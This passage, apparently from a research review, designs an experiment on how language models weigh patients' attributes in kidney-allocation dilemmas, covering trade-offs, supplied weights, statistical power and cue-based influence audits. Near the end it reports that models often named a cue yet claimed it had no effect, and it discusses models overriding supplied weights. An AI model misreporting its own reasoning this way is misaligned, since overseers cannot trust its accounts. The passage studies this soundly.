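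There is less evidence that reasoning brings a model's weights closer to people's. Hosseini and colleagues tested seven models with and without reasoning. With reasoning, five held the patients more responsible, as people do, but the models still overwhelmingly left the allocation to chance. In Takemoto's scaling study, by contrast, reasoning was associated with choices closer to human averages, especially in small models. The two findings are consistent if reasoning mainly prevents misreadings, because a model that refuses to penalise a smoker has read the case correctly and disagrees with the majority.

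Reasoning didn't make choices more orderly in the non-moral trade-offs either. For the three models that Freedman and Toni tested with and without reasoning using the same trained version, the additive formula predicted an average of 84% of choices without reasoning and 82% with it. With reasoning, the models were better at naming the attribute that mattered most. Their answers matched the formula 59% of the time without reasoning and 70% with it, and the rate rose for every model in every subject.

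Any benefit from reasoning might come from the extra text rather than its content. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) controls for this in scenarios where models under pressure act against their own moral judgment. The same model either reasoned about what was at stake before acting or wrote a detailed restatement of the situation within the same word budget. Reasoning about the stakes moved choices further towards the model's own judgment than restating the situation did. OLMo-3 rarely finished its reasoning within the budget, but reasoning still lowered the probability of the choice it judged wrong by 11 points compared with a restatement cut off in the same way. The other comparisons of reasoning on and off have no such control.

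Most of this evidence comes from older or smaller models. The models in the weight-learning experiment and the tests of noticing date from 2024 and early 2025. Apart from GPT-4.1, the models in the main distractor test had three or four billion parameters, and the confidence study covered only open models. We therefore don't know whether the leading models of late 2026 miss relevant details in a story, react to an unpleasant distractor, or split their probabilities evenly between a man and a woman. The triage study included more recent models, such as Claude Fable 5, but tested only one trade-off between two kinds of error. No comparison of reasoning on and off both set two people's moral attributes against each other and swapped the people's positions, so we don't know whether reasoning makes models more consistent on the trade-offs where they are said to fail.

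## How can an experiment tell the explanations apart?

Each experiment so far varied only some of the relevant factors. Oh and Demberg changed the wording but did not set personal attributes against one another. The kidney experiments did set them against one another, but the prompts never specified how much each attribute should count. The prompts in the triage study did specify this, but the study tested only two kinds of error. A single experiment could vary all these factors on the same models, and its results would separate most of the explanations.

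### Forty-four kinds of question

The experiment could use two patients who need the same kidney. The prompt describes both by the same six attributes: age, number of dependents, drinks per day, time on the waiting list, working hours after the transplant and past serious crimes. The researcher varies four things independently:

1. The number of attributes on which the patients differ, from one to six.
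2. Whether the differences conflict, as in a trade-off case, or all favour one patient, as in a dominance case.
3. Whether the prompt supplies a weight for each attribute or leaves the weighting to the model.
4. Whether the choice is moral. In the non-moral version, the model picks one of two delivery vans for a depot, and the vans' six attributes have the same levels and weights as the patients'.

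A trade-off requires at least two differences, so there are six kinds of dominance case and five kinds of trade-off. Each of these 11 kinds appears with and without supplied weights, and with both patients and vans, which makes 11 × 2 × 2 = 44 cells.

Every prompt states all six attributes for both patients, including those on which they match, so a case with one difference is as long as a case with six. A list of weights adds text, so prompts without one need a passage of equal length, such as a note on how the hospital files its records. Some items should also run without the note, because neutral text alone disrupted one small model's answers to clear cases in the distractor study. The dominance cases serve the same purpose as Oh and Demberg's control task but avoid its main flaw, because one patient always goes without the kidney.

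Each attribute needs at least three levels. With only two, an additive judge with weights such as 4, 2 and 1 makes the same choices as a lexicographic one.

The researcher needs to take the most care with the size of the gap between the two totals. In a trade-off the differences partly cancel, so the totals tend to be closer than in a dominance case. Close choices flip more easily, so trade-offs could look harder just because their totals are closer. With supplied weights, the researcher can match the gaps exactly. For example, a dominance case with six one-step leads worth 2 points each has a gap of 12. A trade-off with a two-step lead worth 9 points a step and two one-step deficits worth 3 points each has the same gap, 18 − 6 = 12.

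When the model supplies its own weights, experimenters don't know the gaps in advance. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, faced this problem with choices about how to run an emergency department, where shorter waits required longer opening hours at a unit for minor injuries. For each pair of options, they calculated the break-even weight, at which the two would tie, and then picked pairs that covered a wide range of these weights. Whatever weight a model turns out to have, some pairs will be close for it and others lopsided.

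### Eight versions of every item

Each item appears in eight versions, one for each combination of three choices: which patient gets which label, which label comes first, and whether the list of attributes runs forwards or backwards. The labels should have no familiar order, as in "Patient K" and "Patient T", because listing (B) before (A) confused even the largest of Oh and Demberg's models.

The experiment presents the whole set of items twice, once with a forced choice and once with "no preference" as a third answer. Some of the items with supplied weights should be exact ties, where "no preference" is correct. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, for example, a patient who leads by one step on the first attribute ties with a patient who leads by one step on each of the other two. If a model never answers "no preference" even on these ties, then choosing a patient on other items isn't evidence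 that it has a preference.

### What each explanation predicts

A model fails a cell with supplied weights if it gives the wrong answer, and a cell without them if its choice of patient changes from one version to another. The table shows where each explanation predicts failure.

| Explanation | Dominance, weights supplied | Dominance, weights left open | Trade-off, weights supplied | Trade-off, weights left open | Further sign |
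|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to follow instructions | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | One difference is as hard as six, and vans are as hard as patients |
| Overload | Fails with many differences | Fails with many differences | Fails with many differences | Fails with many differences | Failures increase steadily with each added difference |
| Inability to combine attributes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails, or follows a simpler rule | Trouble begins at two or three differences |
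| No settled weights | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | The point at which the model switches patients moves between versions |
| Indifference | Passes | Fails on attributes the model disregards | Passes | Fails if the model disregards all the attributes that differ | Answers "no preference" when it can |

If a model passes in every column and still disagrees with most people, it weighs the attributes differently than they do, and none of the five explanations applies. If it has trouble combining moral values in particular, as Oh and Demberg suspect, it should fail the trade-offs between patients but pass the same trade-offs between vans.

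Flips on a few trade-offs don't prove that a model's weights are unsettled, because a model with settled weights may also change its answer when a choice is very close. A better test holds one difference fixed and increases another. For example, the younger patient could be 20 years younger in every item, while the older patient has from zero to five dependents. A model with settled weights should switch to the older patient at about the same number of dependents in all eight versions. If a model switches at one dependent in some versions and at four in others, its weights depend on the presentation. If it never switches, it gives dependents very little or no weight.

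Boresta and colleagues' results fill in two of the columns. They tested two small Qwen3.5 models with reasoning switched off, and prompted each to choose from the perspective of a patient, a physician or an operations manager. The larger model, with 27 billion parameters, chose the better option in all ten dominance questions from each perspective. In trade-offs, however, it picked the same option in both presentation orders only 35%, 29% and 61% of the time. Randomness can't account for most of this, because when the researchers repeated a question in the same order, the two answers agreed in at least 75% of cases for every model and perspective. (The repeated questions used other pairs, so the comparison is approximate.)

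This pattern fits both an inability to combine attributes and a lack of settled weights, and only an experiment that supplies the weights could tell the two apart. The dominance questions also came from only five pairs. The smaller model, with nine billion parameters, failed in a simpler way. It chose the worse option in six of its 30 dominance answers, and in all six the better option came second.

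### Two items with supplied weights

The columns with supplied weights can also show how a model goes wrong. Suppose option A is one step better than option B on the first attribute, and B is one step better on the second and third. The prompt gives the number of points a step is worth on each attribute, and the model has to pick the option with more points.

In the first item, the weights are 5, 2 and 2. A leads by 5 points on the first attribute and B leads by 2 + 2 = 4 on the others, so the answer is A. The second item has the same options, but the weights are 5, 3 and 3. B now has 3 + 3 = 6 points to A's 5, so the answer is B.

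| Rule | Weights 5, 2, 2 | Weights 5, 3, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Add the weighted differences | A | B |
| Decide on the most important attribute | A | A |
| Count the attributes on which each option leads | B | B |

These are three standard theories of how people choose, which *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) lists as the weighted additive rule, "take the best" and "tallying". Only the weighted additive rule gives different answers to the two items. With either item alone, two of the rules would give the same answer.

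A single pair of items proves little, since a model that guessed would answer A and then B a quarter of the time. A model that adds correctly may also make occasional errors. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) allows for this by including a *lapse* in its version of tallying, which is a small chance that the chooser picks at random. With a 10% chance of a lapse, an additive chooser gets each item right 95% of the time and both right about 90% of the time.

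Other habits can produce the same choices as these rules. A model that always answers "A" looks lexicographic, so the researcher must swap the option labels in half of the pairs. A model that ignores the supplied weights and favours youth also looks lexicographic if age is the attribute worth 5 points. The researcher can detect this by giving the 5 points to each attribute in turn. When dependents are worth 5 points, a lexicographic model picks the patient with more dependents, whereas a model that favours youth still picks the younger one.

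Another item separates counting from adding with equal weights. If A is three steps better on one attribute and B is one step better on each of two others, adding with equal weights favours A by 3 to 2, but counting favours B by 2 to 1.

The experiment should run these items with the model's reasoning both on and off. A model that writes out its reasoning can solve them as arithmetic problems, which shows that it can apply weights but not that it does so when it answers directly.

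### Inferring the rule from the choices

Without supplied weights there is usually no right answer, so the researcher has to infer the rule. The additive formula that Freedman and Toni fitted to models' choices is a good starting point. It needs a term for position and terms for interactions between attributes:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + θz + Σ wᵢ(kᵢ − tᵢ) + Σ vᵢⱼ(kᵢkⱼ − tᵢtⱼ)

Here *p* is the probability of choosing Patient K, and kᵢ and tᵢ are the scores of Patients K and T on attribute *i*. The constant β₀ measures any preference for the label K. Since *z* is 1 when K comes first and −1 when K comes second, θ measures any preference for the first position. The weight of attribute *i* is wᵢ, and vᵢⱼ measures how much one attribute changes the importance of another. Six attributes form 15 pairs, so there are 15 interaction terms vᵢⱼ. If all are zero, the rule is additive.

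The term should multiply the scores within each patient before taking the difference between patients. If it multiplied the two differences instead, (kᵢ − tᵢ)(kⱼ − tⱼ), swapping the patients' labels would change the sign of both differences and leave their product the same. The term would then favour the same label whichever patient had it.

The researcher fits the formula to some of the items and uses it to predict the choices on the rest. All eight versions of an item must go in the same group, or the formula will be tested on items that were used to fit it. The formula must also predict those choices better than simpler rules do: counting, equal weights, and the best lexicographic rule out of the 720 possible orders of six attributes.

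An experiment also needs to test a rival explanation that uses position alone. In Boresta and colleagues' study, a formula with waiting time, opening hours and presentation order predicted between 85.5% and 90.3% of the smaller model's new choices, depending on the perspective, but always predicting the first option did exactly as well.

For the larger model, they compared the predicted probabilities as well as the predicted choices. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of a choice and the actual result (1 if the model made that choice, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Using the two outcomes as well as presentation order to predict choices, rather than order alone, lowered the score from 0.170 to 0.095 for the patient's perspective and from 0.213 to 0.142 for the manager's. For the physician's perspective, the improvement was too small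 to distinguish from chance. At least two of the three sets of choices therefore depended on the options as well as their order.

Accurate prediction alone doesn't show how a model combines attributes. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted rankings to seven models' choices between outcomes in four subject areas, including animals and countries. The rankings predicted 94.4% of new choices on average. But a ranking that gives every outcome its own score can fit well no matter what process produced the choices.

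Even the correct rule can't predict every answer if the model's answers to the same item vary. Suppose a model gives its more common answer to an item with probability *m*. Two of its answers to that item then agree with probability m² + (1 − m)². If the answers agree 82% of the time, *m* is 0.9, because 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. A rule based on the attributes can then predict at most 90% of the answers, a limit called the *noise ceiling*. The ceiling is somewhat lower if the model answers some items more consistently than others. With a ceiling of 90%, a rule that predicts 86% of the answers is only 4 points below the best possible score. In Freedman and Toni's study, the additive formula matched the model's most common answer to a problem 87.0% of the time, more often than it predicted individual answers.

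An experiment should measure agreement between repeats of an identical prompt and between different versions of an item. Disagreement between repeats shows how random the answers are, and any further disagreement between versions comes from the presentation. Setting the temperature to zero would remove most of the randomness, but a model that had picked an answer 55% of the time would then pick it almost every time, making a close call look like a firm preference. For models that answer without reasoning, it is better to read the probabilities of the two labels directly.

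The experimenter should first fit the formula to each version separately, since averaging can turn contradictory answers into an orderly ranking. If the eight sets of weights agree, the model has stable weights, at least for this kind of prompt. If they disagree, their average may not describe the model's behaviour in any version.

### How many items does it take?

Suppose a model gets 95% of the dominance cases right when the prompt supplies the weights. If its accuracy on trade-offs is really 85%, we want an 80% chance of detecting the fall, a probability known as the *power* of the test. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the number of items needed in each cell is

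n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.15) / (0.95 − 0.85)² ≈ 137

or about 140. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, provides free software for this kind of calculation. Detecting a fall from 95% to 90% would take about 430 items per cell.

Some predictions in the table compare one fall with another. For example, if a model has no settled weights, conflict should make it much less steady when the prompt leaves the weights open but hardly affect it when the prompt supplies them. Such a comparison involves four cells, and each adds uncertainty. If the true rates are 95% in three cells and 85% in the fourth, each cell needs about 210 items by the same reasoning.

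The experiment has 140 items in each of 44 cells, or 6,160 items in total. Each item has eight versions, which makes 49,280 prompts, close to the 50,000 dilemmas that Takemoto gave most of his models in 2024. Running every prompt again with "no preference" allowed doubles the number.

The 140 items must be different items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains why asking the same question repeatedly is a poor substitute. If a model answers each of *n* items *K* times, the variance of its average score is

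(V + S / K) / n

where *V* measures how much the items differ in difficulty and *S* how much the answers to a single item vary. Repetition reduces only the second part. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1, V = 1/12 and S = 1/6. A thousand items answered once each then give a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. Ten items answered a hundred times each also produce a thousand answers, but the standard error is 9.2 points.

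*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, describes the same problem with a formula from survey research. If answers to the same item correlate at ρ, then *k* answers per item inflate the variance by a factor of 1 + ρ(k − 1). In Miller's example ρ is 1/3, so a hundred answers per item inflate the variance by a factor of 34, and the thousand answers are worth about 29 independent ones.

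The eight versions of an item are repeats in this sense too. The researcher should score each item by the share of its versions that the model gets right, and count it once. Items that share a story are also related. If all 140 items come from changing the numbers in one account of a kidney transplant, the results may reflect that account more than trade-offs in general. The researcher should use many scenarios and group items by scenario when calculating margins of error. When Miller did this for existing benchmarks whose questions came in groups, one standard error tripled.

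With so many cells, some differences will look significant by chance, so the researcher should choose the main comparisons in advance and correct for the number of comparisons. Chandrahas reanalysed a ranking of nine models on a test with 14,042 questions. After correction for all 36 possible comparisons, three of the eight gaps between models next to each other in the ranking were not significant.

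### Pushing the model in both directions

The eight versions differ only in ways that shouldn't matter. Another kind of test adds a sentence, or cue, that favours one option, then changes it to favour the other. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, asked five models which of two groups to save from death. The groups had between one and ten members each and differed in gender, age, wealth, handedness or nationality. The researchers presented each choice without a cue, with a cue favouring one group, and with the matching cue favouring the other. One cue stated which group the user would prefer to save.

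Adding a cue shifted how often the models chose a group by an average of 15.0 percentage points. Repeating the original prompts without a cue shifted it by only 1.1 points, so random variation explains little of the effect. Average shifts were similar on two existing benchmarks, with 17.7 points on a test of social stereotypes and 12.3 points on a set of everyday dilemmas.

A single cue can show only that a model's choices can be shifted, but a matched pair, with one cue favouring each of two groups, also tests whether the model is indifferent between them. If it is indifferent and each cue adds 1 to the log-odds of the group it favours, the model should choose the first group 73% of the time with one cue and 27% with the other, equally far from 50%. But in 44.4% of the cases where the models had no detectable preference without a cue, the two cues had significantly different effects. A model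 that splits its choices evenly without a cue is therefore often not simply indifferent.

That even split is an average over all the group sizes. A model that always saved the larger group would also show an even split, even though its choices would depend on how many people were in each group and not on who they were.

Some cues had the opposite of their intended effect. When DeepSeek-V3.2 used reasoning to choose between five young people and six old ones, it normally saved the six. With a cue in favour of the old, it saved the young in six of eight answers. That sample is too small to prove anything about this case, but across the whole rescue task, 17.7% of the significant effects were the opposite of what the cue intended. In such cases, the models' written reasoning often included objections to discrimination or bias. A model that reacts against pressure to favour one nationality may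 be treating people equally on principle, in which case its even split does not show a lack of values.

One type of cue gave three examples in which the smaller group was chosen. Reasoning more than tripled this cue's effect in the rescue task but weakened the effects of appeals to emotion and to the user's preference. The examples give the model information about the rule it should follow, as supplied weights do, so following them may be a reasonable response to the prompt rather than a fault.

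The experiment had to measure the cues' effects directly because the models' answers about them were unreliable. In 78% of the answers from cases where a cue had significantly backfired, the model correctly identified the cue but said it had made no difference.

In the 44-cell experiment, pairs of cues would be most useful in the trade-offs. When the weights are supplied, a user's preference should not change the answer. When they aren't, the preference should change the answer only in close choices if the model has settled weights, but could also change it in lopsided ones if the model has no settled weights.

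### What supplied weights and forced choices leave out

When the prompt supplies the weights, the experiment tests both whether the model can combine the attributes and whether it will follow instructions. A model might be able to add up the points and still give the kidney to a parent when the prompt says that dependents count for nothing. The van task helps separate the two, because it requires the same arithmetic but gives the model little reason to depart from the weights. If the model applies the weights to vans but not to patients, and its errors consistently favour the same kind of patient, it is probably overriding the instructions.

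Another way to avoid the problem is to train the model on example choices that reflect the intended attribute weights, as Plunkett and colleagues did. The result then doesn't depend on whether the model follows an instruction, but the experiment tests a retrained model, which may weigh attributes differently from the original.

Pairwise choices can also hide whether a model is indifferent or conflicted. Flanigan and Si distinguish the two by adding up the reasons for each option separately. The sum of the two totals measures how much is at stake, and the difference between them measures how clearly the reasons favour one side. People are indifferent when little is at stake, and conflicted when a lot is at stake but the difference is comparatively small.

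The table shows this with invented scores. A case counts as indifference when the sum is below 2 points, and as conflict when the difference is less than a quarter of the sum.

| Case | Reasons for A | Reasons for B | Sum | Difference | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little at stake | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Indifferent |
| The same, with A improved by 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | Prefers A |
| Much at stake | 51 | 50 | 101 | 1 | Conflicted |
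| The same, with A improved by 3 | 54 | 50 | 104 | 4 | Conflicted |

The additive formula uses only the difference, so it makes the same prediction for the first and third cases. A small improvement to one option can distinguish them, because someone who was indifferent will now choose that option, while someone who was torn will still be undecided. The experiment could include such improvements and split "no preference" into two answers, "it makes no difference" and "there are strong reasons on both sides".

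Forcing a choice can also distort the weights a researcher infers. In one of Flanigan and Si's simulations, people who felt torn or indifferent decided by their most important priority, and the learning program overestimated that priority's weight in 38 of 40 runs. Forced choices can therefore make someone who weighs several attributes look more lexicographic than they are.

When the simulated people could say they were undecided, the program learned their weights much faster. In one setting, its total error fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions, but with forced choices it was still 0.16 after 100. The simulation assumes that people report indecision accurately, and Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might use the option to avoid the effort of deciding. A language model might overuse it too, for instance if it was trained to avoid taking sides.

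Some priorities don't show up in pairwise choices because they concern the pattern of decisions rather than any single one. Suppose someone has two food parcels to give out, and mainly wants two people to get one each but slightly favours the one who is a relative. If we ask who should get one parcel without saying where the other goes, the wish for equality doesn't favour either person, so only the slight preference for the relative affects the choice. A researcher who learned from such questions would conclude that the relative should get both parcels, which is nearly the opposite of what the giver wants.

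A model that aims to treat men and women equally across many decisions would have the same difficulty with a single pair of patients, and its answers might look arbitrary. A researcher could test for this by asking for decisions on ten such pairs in one prompt and checking whether the model divides the kidneys more evenly between men and women than when it decides each case separately.
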